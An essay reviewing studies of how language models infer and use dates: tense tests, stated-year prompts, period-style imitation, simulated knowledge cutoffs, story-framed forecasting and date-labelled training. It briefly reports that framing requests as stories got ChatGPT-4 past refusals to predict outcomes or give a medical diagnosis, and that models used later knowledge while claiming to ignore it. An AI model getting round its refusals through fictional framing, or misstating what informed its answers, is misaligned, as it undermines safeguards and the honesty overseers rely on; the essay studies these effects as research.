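Suppose a model gives 2023 and 2050 a 50% probability each before it sees any text, and gives a certain paragraph twenty times as much probability under a 2050 heading as under a 2023 heading. When it sees the paragraph without a date, it should give 2050 a probability of 20/21, or about 95%. If it still gives 50%, its answers don't fit any single probability distribution over dates and texts.

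Van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year in the prompt often changed the year that tuned models gave, but usually not their verb tenses. Surface association predicts such mismatches, because a model may learn which words follow a date separately from which dates fit a set of words. Under conditioning theory, they have to be errors.

A mismatch between two measures is evidence only if both concern the same date. A story written in 2023 and set in 2050 has two present dates, the author's and the narrator's. A model could keep track of both and give either one, depending on the question.

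The text may also contain too little information to identify the date. A reader of the post gave the example of "Saturday, Last Quarter", the weekday and phase of the moon on 10 January 2026. Many dates fit that description, so failing to recover the original one doesn't make a model inconsistent. The test should compare probabilities instead.

Even a real contradiction may only mean that the model is weak. The post's author describes a brother who gave Claude, a tuned model, samples of his emails to teach it his style. Claude summarised the style as clear, concise and professional, then wrote emails that sounded like Spock, whereas the brother's own emails weigh options and express uncertainty. The author suspects that Claude had little training in turning samples into a description it could write from. A model might similarly infer a text's date fairly well but use it poorly when writing.

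Testing larger models helps to separate the two explanations. If the contradictions come from limited ability, they should shrink as models improve, and the remaining errors should scatter around the right answer. If they come from associations, the errors should follow word frequencies, with each detail shifting towards whatever most often appears near the cue.

Researchers can also check whether details agree within each sample. Suppose a model's samples each mention a president and the price of coffee, and each detail fits 2050 in half the samples and 2023 in the other half. If the model settles on one year per sample, both details should fit the same year in nearly every sample. If the details vary independently, about half the samples should mix the two years. Mixed samples would be good evidence for surface association. Consistent samples would be weaker evidence against it, because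 the first detail becomes part of the context and can influence the second by association alone.

### What each view predicts

Both rival views also apply to expertise and authorship. Many web pages that mention Terence Tao near an analysis exercise are students' solutions to problems from his textbook. A model that imitates such pages would write a student's solution under his name, perhaps a good one. A model that follows associations would use more of the vocabulary found near Tao's name, but there would be no particular reason to expect fewer mistakes.

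| Question | Conditioning theory | Present-day imitation | Surface association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which year does the model write from? | The year that best fits the whole prompt, with tense, office-holders and prices in agreement | A year before the cutoff, with any later date treated as part of the content | No single year; some details follow the date and others don't |
| Does a future date yield a forecast or fiction? | A forecast if the model accepts the page as a real future; otherwise usually fiction | Ordinary prose just after the cutoff, then more fiction and speculation as the date gets further away | A mixture of news phrasing and science-fiction vocabulary |
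| Does claimed expertise raise quality? | Yes, if the evidence for it is credible; an unsupported claim does little | Only to the level of existing pages that make similar claims | Style changes reliably; accuracy may not |
| Who does the model infer wrote the text? | Whoever best explains all the evidence, including an AI, even against the byline | A kind of writer common before the cutoff | Whichever name goes with the topic and wording, even if the continuation suits somebody else |

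## Which year a model writes from

In early 2023, before any systematic test, Hubinger and colleagues informally observed that GPT-3.5 seemed to write from the standpoint of someone living at the time, even when they explicitly instructed it otherwise. Given a future date, it tended to use "today" to mean the present rather than the date in the prompt. They report this in one sentence without samples, and the GPT-3.5 models they name are tuned rather than base models.

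The other observation comes from janus, who had research access to the base version of GPT-4. When given more than a couple of paragraphs of janus's writing, the model usually dated the text to 2020 or 2021, which was too early. OpenAI has said that most of GPT-4's training data end in September 2021, so the guesses fell just before the cutoff. Any model that had never seen later text might do the same. This observation concerns the year the model assumes by default and doesn't show what happens when the prompt states a different year.

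A default year near the cutoff is compatible with conditioning theory and both of its rivals. The three theories differ on whether a stated date changes that year, and whether everything else in the text changes with it.

### The default year in a base model's verbs

The best measurements of the default year come from the "In [year] there" test, which van Adrichem and colleagues ran on 13 base models. The test finds the year at which a model's verbs switch from the past tense to the present or future. That year was 0.85 years from the training cutoff on average and never more than two years away. OLMo2-1B and Llama 3.1 8B both have a December 2023 cutoff, but OLMo2-1B switched at 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B at 2022. An older method, which looks for the month whose version of Wikipedia a model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average for the same 13 models.

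The result held up under most changes of wording. In one check, the researchers put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and compared the probabilities of whole sentences. The shift from past to present tense still came at about the cutoff. But when they added a month to the original fragment, OLMo2-7B switched at January 2029, five years after its cutoff. Its tense year without the month was 2024.

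A model can complete "In 2018 there" correctly without any notion of the present. Pages written before 2018 mostly continue the phrase with "will", while later pages mostly use "was". With no other clue to the page's date, a model that followed conditioning theory would average over the possible dates. A table of how often each word follows the phrase would give nearly the same answer, because its counts already include pages from all those dates.

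OLMo2 was trained in two stages, and its tense year shifted with the data. After the first stage, on general web text, the tense year was 2021 for the smaller model and 2022 for the larger. After the second, on a smaller curated collection, it was 2023 and 2024, respectively. The researchers also counted how often the exact phrase "In [year] there" preceded each verb in samples of the same data. Those counts implied a year of 2020 for the first stage's data and 2024 for the second's.

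Two further experiments give clearer evidence for surface association. In one, the prompt named an event instead of a year, for example "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, so a writer in 2023 who knew the date would continue with "will". The researchers tried 29 such phrases, covering events from 2010 to 2028, on base and tuned versions of OLMo2. The past tense stayed more probable throughout, even for future events. The models may not have learned some of the dates, but the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics, also on the list, had been in the news since 2017. The verb's tense seems to depend more on whether the prompt contains the digits of a year than on any inference about when the event happens.

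In the other experiment, the researchers found a single direction in OLMo2-7B's internal activity, at the last token of the year, that controls the tense. When they ran the model on a past year but copied in the value of this direction from a future year, the predicted verb usually changed to suit the future year. In several early layers, the swap worked more than 90% of the time even when the copied value came from a number in a sum, such as the 1953 in "16 * 1850 + 1953 is". In those layers, the mechanism apparently responds to any number that looks like a year.

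### Asking a base model for the year

Base models do much worse when the prompt asks directly for the year. On the same ten prompts, the smaller OLMo2 base model gave an average year of 2011 and the larger one gave 2016. The larger model's answers had a standard deviation of 3.8 years, and it put only about 6% probability on the year it chose. Both averages are well before the cutoff, and neither matches the year implied by the models' verbs.

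Van Adrichem and colleagues tested facts that change over time by having the OLMo2 models complete sentences about 18 recurring events and offices, such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff only 4% of the time. They gave a real but outdated answer 81% of the time and an invalid one 15% of the time. The outdated answers didn't consistently match any one earlier year.

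This looks like the mixture of dates that surface association predicts, but conditioning theory can also explain it. A sentence about "the most recent Summer Olympics" could come from a page written in 2005, 2013 or 2022, and the training data includes pages from all three years, so a good predictor should often name Athens or London. A story that begins "The year is" can be set in any year. An undated fragment has no single correct year, so disagreement between the answers is weak evidence that the model is inconsistent. A better test would state the date in the prompt and check whether the details in the model's continuation agree with it.

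Much of tuned models' consistency on this question comes from learning to follow instructions, but the dates in the tuning data largely determine which year they give. The researchers tuned OLMo2-1B on instruction data after deleting every example containing a number of 1000 or above, and the resulting model answered 2021 whenever it gave a year. When they kept those examples, the model answered 2023, the most common year in the tuning data.

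### Telling a model what year it is

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested whether a stated date changes a model's standpoint. Their system prompt, a passage placed before the conversation to set its terms, read "The current year is" followed by a target year. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250 and measured both the year the model declared when asked and the model's tense year.

The main subjects were two tuned versions of OLMo2-1B. One had ordinary instruction tuning, and the other had the same tuning with "The current year is 2023" as its system prompt, to teach it to use such a line. The second model's declared year was exactly right for 94.6% of the targets, with an average error of less than six months, but its tense year matched for only 1.7%. For the ordinary version, the figures were 50.7% for declared year and 1.4% for tense year.

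With 2058 as the target year in the system prompt, the specially tuned model gave 2058 as the current year, but its verbs switched from the past tense to the present and future for events from 2030 onward, 28 years too early. A target of 2041 moved the switch only to 2024, and a target of 2223 left it at 2023. With a target of 1988, the switch came at 2022, so the model gave the current year as 1988 but still tended to use "was" for years like 2010.

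Even the 1.7%, or six of 351 target years, overstates the effect of the prompt. The tense year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so every match must have come from a target in those 12 years, close to where the verbs would have switched tense anyway.

For these small models, the result is hard to reconcile with a single inference about when the text was written. Fiction doesn't explain it, because a novelist in 2023 who sets a story in 2058 will normally have the narrator describe 2040 in the past tense. Imitation of a present-day writer fits a little better, since the stated year could be part of the content while the verb tenses fit the real writer's date. But few competent writers would say the year is 2058 and then write "In 2040 there will". Surface association predicts this kind of mismatch between the stated year and the verb tense.

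Larger tuned models weaken this conclusion. The researchers repeated the test on other models, counting only exact matches:

| Tuned model | Declared year matches | Tense year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

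Qwen3.5-27B's tense year matched for about 187 targets, far too many for its default year to explain. A stated date can therefore change the verb tenses that at least some models use. Size alone doesn't explain which ones, since Qwen3.5-9B almost never matched while the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B matched for over a third of the targets. Gemma3-4B did better on verb tense than on the direct question, so the declared year isn't always easier to change than the tense year. The test requires an exact match, so a tense year of 2057 for a target of 2058 counts as a failure.

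All of this prompting evidence comes from tuned models, most of them small, that were given the tense test as an instruction. A base model has no system prompt, so "The current year is 2058" would be an odd sentence in its input. A closer test of the theory would give a base model the top of a news report dated 2058, let the article run for a paragraph, and then measure the tense of the verb after "In 2040 there". Conditioning theory predicts a past-tense verb if the model treats 2058 as the article's date, even a fictional one.

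### Prompts set in the past

A past date should be much easier for a model than a future one, because the training data contain many pages from 1913, for example, but none from 2058. A model continuing text from 1913 should be able to draw on real examples, and both conditioning theory and present-day imitation predict that it will.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) gave GPT-4o, a tuned model, paragraphs from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and had it continue each passage in the same style. They then dated the real passages and the continuations with another model, which they had trained to estimate publication dates from prose. Its estimates were most often in the early twentieth century for the real passages and in the twenty-first for the continuations. Giving GPT-4o 20 sample passages instead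 of one didn't help. The gap between the distributions of estimated dates for the continuations and the real passages was 0.310 with one sample and 0.350 with 20, where zero means the distributions are identical.

One of the passages describes early cinema equipment and ends just before a discussion of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued it with the disadvantages of flash for "wildlife and candid human photography", in the style of a modern product guide. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, continued the same passage with collodion paper and gelatine plates, and gave a temperature below which the developed image would become too dark. Its content made less sense, but the style was right. The distribution of dates for GPT-1914's continuations was only 0.006 from the real one.

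Twenty authentic passages are strong evidence of when a text was written, so according to conditioning theory they should have changed the style a great deal. Tuning may explain why they didn't, since it trains a model to prefer one kind of answer. In a separate test with questions, up to a fifth of the outputs, depending on the model, contained disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that", which no writer in 1914 would have included. An assistant answers questions about the past this way, but a base model might well not.

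A follow-up study, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), does include base models. Its 866 questions are based on texts published between 1831 and 1930, and each comes with a description of its source, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. For models whose probabilities were available, the study compared the probability of the real answer with those of several alternatives that were either wrong or anachronistic in style. On questions that required filling in a missing phrase or sentence, the base version of talkie, the model trained on text up to 1930, gave the real answer the highest probability 39.5% of the time. A base model of the same size trained on web text did so 18.2% of the time, and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, a newer base model, 12.6%.

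Each question had three to seven alternatives to the real answer, so random choice would score between 12.5% and 25% on questions with a single real answer. Both of these web-trained base models scored in the bottom half of that range, and two older Qwen models scored below it, even though the prompt named the period. The models seem to have assigned the alternatives, some of them in modern prose, at least as high a probability as the authentic text. This suggests that tuning isn't the only obstacle. However, a model trained mostly on modern writing may give smooth modern sentences a high probability whatever period the prompt names. Measuring the effect of the date itself would require comparing scores on the same questions with and without it.

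The ranking changed when models wrote their own answers. Commercial models did much better than models trained only on old text, although none was fully convincing. Writing a plausible period answer takes general ability as well as the right style, and the historical models are small.

### Ignoring later knowledge

A writer in 2018 didn't know about the COVID-19 pandemic. If stating a date in the prompt made a model write from that date, its text should leave out later events and all their consequences.

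Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three tuned models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B) to answer as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. When the question asked directly about something that had changed, such as who was president, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time. It worked about 70% of the time for words that had changed their meaning, such as "TikTok" with a cutoff around 2010. But it worked only 19.2% of the time when the answer depended on a later event that the question didn't mention. For example, a model with a simulated cutoff in 2018 should give 2020 as the year of the Tokyo Olympics. If it gives 2021, the year the Games took place because of the pandemic, it has used knowledge it was supposed to ignore.

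The stated date changed the answer when the question was about the date or something closely tied to it, but had much less effect on questions about its consequences. This resembles the difference between declared years and verb tenses. Models trained to reason at length did better on the consequences. With one version of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72.3% of these questions, compared with 15.2% for DeepSeek-V3. Some of the failure may therefore come from not working through the implications, which would be a limit of ability rather than a sign that the model has no consistent date.

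The wording of the instruction also matters. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their cutoff in a short sentence and then recall a relevant dated fact before answering. They asked the tuned Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the cutoff set zero to nine years before the event. The model correctly answered "no" 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with the two added steps. On the questions about consequences, the same steps raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 50.5% to 66.4%, while asking it to think step by step lowered accuracy to 25.1%. Step-by-step reasoning may bring up the later events that the model is supposed to leave out.

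These percentages depend heavily on the set-up. In Asai and colleagues' test, GPT-4o with the plain instruction succeeded on 56.7% of the consequence questions by a looser standard, which counts any changed answer as a success. Gao and colleagues had found 14.4% with questions from the same collection. Some of the difference may be because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

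Later knowledge can also influence an answer without appearing in it. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine tuned models questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had been settled before every model's training cutoff, and others were settled after every cutoff. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the performance gap between them. The models trained most heavily to reason almost never mentioned later events in their written reasoning, yet they had a larger remaining gap than the other models.

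The later questions could simply have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did clearly better on these, although it did slightly worse on questions whose answers neither model could have seen.

A model can also avoid using later knowledge without answering as someone at the earlier date would. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) asked tuned models to suppose that it was a date in the past and predict a company's share price a year later. Among prices GPT-4o could recall when asked directly, 86.6% of its predictions were within 3% of the real price when it had no further instruction. An explicit warning not to use later information reduced this to 7.2%, but GPT-4o's average distance from human analysts' forecasts rose from about 72 to 491. An informed person at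 the time would have guessed somewhere near the analysts' forecasts, so the warning didn't make GPT-4o predict as that person would.

The same study found more leakage when the simulated date was close to the event. When asked for the exact date of an unpredictable event, GPT-4o gave it 67.3% of the time if the simulated date was a week before the event and 12.1% of the time if it was a year before. These figures again count only dates the model could recall. This pattern suggests a loose association between dates and events more than a sharp boundary between past and future.

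Leakage is weaker evidence against conditioning theory than it first appears. Hardly anybody in September 2022 would begin a page with "Suppose it is September 2022", so a model that inferred the prompt's origin should conclude that somebody wrote it later. Later writers who pretend not to know the outcome often reveal it by accident, so conditioning theory predicts leakage, as does present-day imitation. Continuations of real passages from 1905 to 1914 are a better test, because the passages are authentic even though the instructions around them are modern.

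### Changing the year by training

Hubinger and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on a small collection of text) as another way of conditioning a model. If they are right, fine-tuning on text from a different year should change the model's whole standpoint, perhaps more reliably than a sentence in the prompt would.

van Adrichem and colleagues tried this by adding a constant to every number that looked like a year in OLMo2-1B's instruction data. With 35 added, 2023 becomes 2058. They trained eight models with different shifts and compared them with prompting and with direct edits to the network's weights. In this table, each cell gives the declared year and then the tense year. The prompting column is for the model that had seen a year in its system prompt during tuning.

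| Target year | Prompting | Training on shifted years | Editing the link between years and tenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988, 2022 | 1988, 2020 | 2023, 1988 |
| 2017 | 2017, 2020 | 2017, 2020 | 2022, 2017 |
| 2041 | 2041, 2024 | 2041, 2040 | 2023, 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058, 2030 | 2058, 2050 | 2023, 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223, 2023 | 2223, 2022 | 2022, 2223 |

Training moved the declared year almost perfectly. For 2041 and 2058 it also moved the verbs most of the way, which prompting didn't, but for 1988 and 2223 it completely failed to move them. Word counts offer a likely explanation. Adding 35 to the years turns "In 2010 there was" into "In 2045 there was", so the model is trained on many later years paired with past-tense verbs. Subtracting 35 gives "In 1975 there was", a pairing the model had already learned. Adding 200 produces past-tense sentences about the 2100s and 2200s but few about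 the 2030s, so the first switch to the future tense stays at about 2022. If this explanation is right, the verbs moved where training supplied new pairs of years and tenses, as surface association predicts, and the shift needn't mean that the model concluded it was living in the 2050s.

Weight edits also show that the year a model declares is separate from the year its verb tenses imply. Editing the link between years and verb tenses brought the tense year within six years of every target, but the model still declared the year to be 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the declared year changed it, but the verb tenses still implied the early 2020s.

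For imitating past styles, fine-tuning clearly works better than prompting. Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller tuned model, on about 2,000 passages from 1905 to 1914 with their continuations. The dating model's estimates for its output then came within 0.002 of the distribution for real prose, slightly closer than GPT-1914's. But when expert readers saw four answers to the same question and had to pick the one from a period source, they chose the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and an answer from one of the two models that had only a prompt 14% of the time. For this test, the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on only about 200 passages, chosen because they treat subjects that people now understand differently.

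On the later benchmark, fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score on missing phrases and sentences from 8.6% to 36.2%, close to talkie's. Its score on open-ended answers suited to a particular writer and time rose only from 9.5% to 14.9%, and its score on questions of knowledge and inference fell slightly, from 37.0% to 34.4%. Fine-tuning therefore taught the model much more about how people wrote than about what they would have said or known. This pattern is easier to explain by surface association than by a general change in the date the model infers.

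For past dates, researchers can also train a model from scratch on text from the period. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. They measured the probability the model assigned to dated descriptions of historical events. Models trained on historical text assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities changed little across the centuries.

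Even this method can let in modern text, because scanned books carry library stamps, catalogue notes and other modern additions. Luo and colleagues point out that talkie can name the US president of 1936, six years after its training data supposedly end. To keep modern language out of their own model's instruction tuning, they accepted only answers built from words in the historical source passage, plus a short list of function words. They argue that just asking a modern model to write the answers in an old style would have let modern language in.

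## Whether a future date yields forecasts or fiction

Researchers cannot yet compare a page that a model writes for 2050 with real pages from that year. Instead, they have asked models whether future-dated text looks genuine, and have tested models on dates after their training cutoff but before the experiment, when the researchers already knew the outcome. Almost all of this work used tuned models. Most of what researchers know about models without assistant training comes from experiments that changed how the models were trained.

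### Asking whether future-dated news is authentic

Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, a tuned model, excerpts from newspaper articles with different dates and asked it whether each was authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. It did so even when nothing in the text pointed to a particular year, so the date alone must have changed the answer.

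Rejecting the articles was correct, since no genuine newspaper articles from 2050 existed in 2022, and a model that places itself at the time of its training should reject them. The result fits both a counterfactual present and present-day imitation, and it counts against the idea that this model took future dates at face value. It doesn't show what the model would have written if it had continued the articles, or that the model took them for fiction, since a misprinted date would also make an article look wrong. Hubinger and colleagues say only that they "weakly believe" GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction.

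Other answers suggest that the model wasn't reasoning about the date. It could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, even though a date too late to be genuine should be less believable if it is later still. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in the midterm elections dated to an odd-numbered year, when the US holds no midterms, and one about snow in New York dated to July. Surface association explains these answers well, because a year can make "inauthentic" more or less likely without any comparison with the article. But a weak model that tried to infer the article's origin might make the same mistakes.

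Some models contain better information about time than these answers suggest. In 2024, Price, Panickssery and colleagues found that probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, could separate past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

These tests led Hubinger and colleagues to withdraw the example that used a future date in place of the ARC label, because the effect "wasn't clearly real". The withdrawal removes an apparent case of a future date producing a more serious attempt at research, and it is a good reason to distrust any other case that rests on one pair of samples. It isn't evidence that dates have no effect.

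### Stories set after the cutoff

The best-known claim that a future setting produces real forecasts comes from Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*. The study tested ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, which are tuned assistants rather than base models. A later version of the paper has "Base ChatGPT" in its title, but "base" there means only that nobody had trained the models further for forecasting.

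The experiment took place between April and June 2023 and concerned events up to September 2022. The models' stated cutoff was September 2021. For the 2022 Academy Awards, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which was most likely to win. The story prompt asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony and the presenter reads out the same nominees, ending with the announcement of the winner. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times. The table shows how often each model named the real winner.

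| Award and winner | ChatGPT-3.5, direct | ChatGPT-3.5, story | ChatGPT-4, direct | ChatGPT-4, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting Actor: Troy Kotsur | 1% | 2% | 25% | 100% |
| Actor: Will Smith | 17% | 80% | 19% | 97% |
| Supporting Actress: Ariana DeBose | 34% | 73% | 35% | 99% |
| Actress: Jessica Chastain | mostly Kristen Stewart | mostly Olivia Colman | 13% | 42% |
| Picture: *CODA* | 0% | 0% | 2% | 18% |

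These percentages are less impressive than they look, because a hundred runs of one prompt measure how strongly the model prefers an answer and are little evidence of how often its forecasts come true. Its forecasts were tested on only five awards from one evening. For each of the four acting awards, the person ChatGPT-4 named most often in its stories was the actual winner. Random guessing would get all four right once in 625 attempts, but ChatGPT-4's training data covered most of 2021, when many people already considered Smith a strong contender, and the prompt listed the nominees, which the Academy announced months after the cutoff.

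Refusals explain much of the difference between the two prompts. When asked directly about Best Actor, ChatGPT-4 made no prediction almost half the time and gave several names in another 26% of runs. It named Smith alone in 19 runs and Denzel Washington in 7, so it chose Smith 73% of the time when it named one actor. Counting only those runs narrows the gap with the story prompt from 78 percentage points to 24. For Best Actress, something besides refusal must have contributed, because leaving out the refusals raises Chastain's share only from 13% to about 22%, which is close to chance with five nominees and well below the 42% in stories.

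Pham and Cunningham suspect that OpenAI discouraged its models from making predictions because people could use the predictions for gambling or financial advice. In their medical example, ChatGPT-4 declined to diagnose somebody who had a headache and blood in the urine, but when they asked for a scene from a play, it wrote a doctor who listed infections, kidney stones and cancer as possible causes. They also think storytelling itself might improve prediction, but call this speculation.

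Leaked knowledge is harder to rule out. OpenAI says that most of GPT-4's training data end in September 2021, so some may be later. To check for leaks, Pham and Cunningham asked about things that earlier text couldn't have revealed, including winning lottery numbers, the highest-grossing films of early 2022, and the final four teams and winner of that year's college basketball tournament. Both models failed with both kinds of prompt. The lottery numbers are a poor check because a model could easily have read them without being able to recall them. The basketball result is a better check because it was so widely reported. The assistants had also finished the Oscar prompts before OpenAI offered web search to ChatGPT subscribers in May 2023.

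The Best Picture results are also evidence against a large leak into the training data. A model trained on much coverage of the ceremony should have named *CODA* in more than 18% of its stories. A few stray articles could still have made the model more likely to name some of the winners, and it is a little suspicious that ChatGPT-4 named Kotsur in all 100 stories when ChatGPT-3.5 named J. K. Simmons in 83.

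ChatGPT-4 may also have picked Kotsur because his win made the best scene. He was the first deaf man to win an acting Oscar, and a family watching that happen at home is an appealing story. If that is why the model picked him, it was right because the Academy happened to choose the nominee who best suited the story. Running the same prompt for years in which the most moving nominee lost would be a simple test of this explanation.

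### Inflation and unemployment in a story

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly inflation and unemployment rates. Neither model gave any figures in response to the direct prompt, so its accuracy can't be compared with that of the stories. In stories where an unnamed economist lectured to students, ChatGPT-4's range of answers included the real inflation rate in only four months. In stories where Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gave a speech in October 2022, the ranges were wider and the results were better. For unemployment, the typical answer followed the real decline over the year, and the range included the true figure every month.

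Powell's inflation figures were closer to what American consumers had expected in surveys than to what happened. A model recalling reports from 2022 should have given the real numbers, so these answers probably came from views already common in 2021 rather than from leaked data.

They don't look much like careful extrapolation either. For October 2021, one month after the cutoff, the middle 90% of ChatGPT-4's answers ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. A forecaster who knew the summer's figures would have been fairly confident about October and less confident about the following August, but the model was about as accurate at eleven months as at one. Another version of the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the embargo on Russian oil and gas, which should have raised the inflation forecasts. Instead, ChatGPT-4's typical inflation forecast fell, which moved it further from the truth, and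 its unemployment forecasts also became less accurate. This true information should have helped if the model had inferred the state of the world in October 2022 from the prompt.

### A larger comparison

Lu (2025) came closest to a replication in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, giving 12 tuned models 334 Metaculus questions about events between July and September 2024, after the models' cutoffs. The direct prompt and the story prompt included the same summaries of recent news. The story was a script set on the day the answer became known, in which the well-known forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event.

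Lu scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The story worsened the scores of 11 of the 12 models. OpenAI's o3, the best with direct questions, went from 0.135 to 0.199, and DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.180 to 0.269, worse than always answering 50%. Only Qwen3-235B improved, from 0.192 to 0.187. On a further 130 questions, for which Lu had collected the news on the day each question opened, the story worsened the scores of 10 of the 12 models.

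These models nearly always answered the direct question, so the story could no longer help by avoiding refusals, and its benefit disappeared. That makes refusals the most likely explanation for much of the original result. But the studies also differ in other ways. Lu's models had recent news to work from, and their story showed two pundits discussing a forecast rather than a presenter opening an envelope. A story may still help an older model predict some kinds of event.

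Lu's prompt stated emphatically that Silver and Tetlock never get things wrong, because without this the models sometimes wrote scripts in which the two had made a bad forecast and sighed about it. Experts make a better scene when they turn out to be wrong, so storytelling probably affected some of the forecasts.

### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) changes only the date, whereas the experiments with stories also change the genre. The prompt gives today's date and the US interest rate, growth and inflation, then asks for a forecast one year ahead. One version gives the real date of the statistics, and the other gives the same statistics but dates them February 2030. Both tell the model to ignore everything it knows about the world after a point three years before the real date, apart from the statistics in the prompt.

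The study examined whether economists can trust a model's "forecasts" of years that its training data cover. If a model obeys the instruction, the date shouldn't affect its forecasts, because both versions of the prompt contain the same numbers and allow the same knowledge. The study tested three tuned models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 samples for each version. All three failed, giving different forecasts in the two versions for interest rates, inflation and growth, most noticeably around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

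In November 2008, growth was 0.8%, inflation 3.7% and the interest rate 1%. Given these statistics with their real date, the models mostly interpreted them as the beginning of a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates. When the same statistics were dated 2030, the models put more emphasis on the risk of rising inflation. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its recession forecast only by the low interest rate, without mentioning any event of the period. But it drew a different conclusion from the same rate when the date was 2030, so its stated reasons were apparently not the whole explanation for its forecast.

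For May 2021, the models forecast faster growth when the prompt gave the real date because they recognised the recovery from the pandemic. In the 2030 versions that Eliseev and Seleznev read, the models hardly ever referred to events after the permitted period. So a future date seems to have helped the models avoid using later events, which they couldn't do with the real date.

In these tests, models given a date in 2030 produced general economic reasoning that would suit any year with the same statistics. They wrote no science fiction and nothing specific to 2030. The prompt was a request for an explanation and a percentage, which left little room for anything else. A prompt containing only the opening of a 2030 news report would allow a much wider range of continuations, and a base model might well produce something different.

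Eliseev and Seleznev also tested whether the choice of future date in the prompt affects the forecasts. They moved the cutoff for permitted knowledge forward to August 2025, took statistics from five different dates and tried future dates up to 2035. Most forecasts changed little. Some drift would be expected if the models had worked out how the economy might develop by 2035, although the statistics in the prompt may have made the year irrelevant. The main exception was that some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. The question was about full-year growth, which should largely remove seasonal effects, so this looks more like an association with the month's name than a judgement about the economy.

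A second version of the test let the models use everything up to the real date. The forecasts still differed from those for 2030, which could be legitimate, since an economist in May 2021 would also have known about the pandemic. But some answers also used events from after the supposed date of the forecast. One Qwen3 forecast, supposedly made in August 2008, referred to the sharp fall in oil prices at the end of that year.

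### Putting dates on the training text

Training might help if prompting alone doesn't reliably produce forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues suggest labeling training documents with their true dates and web addresses, placed between special tags at random points in the text. A user could then supply a date, or type the opening tag and let the model fill in its estimate of when the text was written. Developers would have to keep deliberately false labels out of the training data. Users could still put false dates in prompts, because the model would have learned what labels mean only from training.

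Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) had already tried a simple form of date label in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. They used T5, a model that fills gaps in a text instead of continuing it and has no training as an assistant. They trained one version further on news from 2010 to 2018 with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each example, and another on the same news without labels, then tested both on news from 2019 and 2020.

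One measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for each token, so lower is better. On the later news, the model with labels had a perplexity of 13.6, compared with 14.4 for the model without them. The gap was smaller on news from the training years, at 11.3 with labels and 11.7 without. Labels therefore helped with text from up to two years after the training news ended. A separate model trained only on 2018 news did much worse on the later news, at 23.3, so being close in time did not make up for having less data.

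The label improved results by helping the model carry forward facts that had stayed the same. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the unlabelled model answered Janet Yellen, who had left the post in 2018, while the labelled model correctly answered Jerome Powell, her successor. When Dhingra and colleagues tested facts that change, such as who holds an office or which team a footballer plays for, none of the models could predict changes that came after training. The labelled model did place the politician Nigel Farage in the Brexit Party in 2019, but the original T5 had been trained on web pages collected in April 2019, which probably mentioned the new party.

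The labelled model learned something about which facts were likely to change. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that had been correct in 2018 and moved the label forward year by year to 2029. The model's confidence fell faster for facts that had already changed during the training years than for those that hadn't. They also asked, in a set of only 86 questions, where certain things would be in future years. A sensible forecaster should be much surer of the location of the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, than of the next NBA All-Star Game, which moves every year. The labelled model's uncertainty about fixed and rarely changing locations stayed roughly level until 2022 and then began to rise, even for things that would almost certainly stay where they were.

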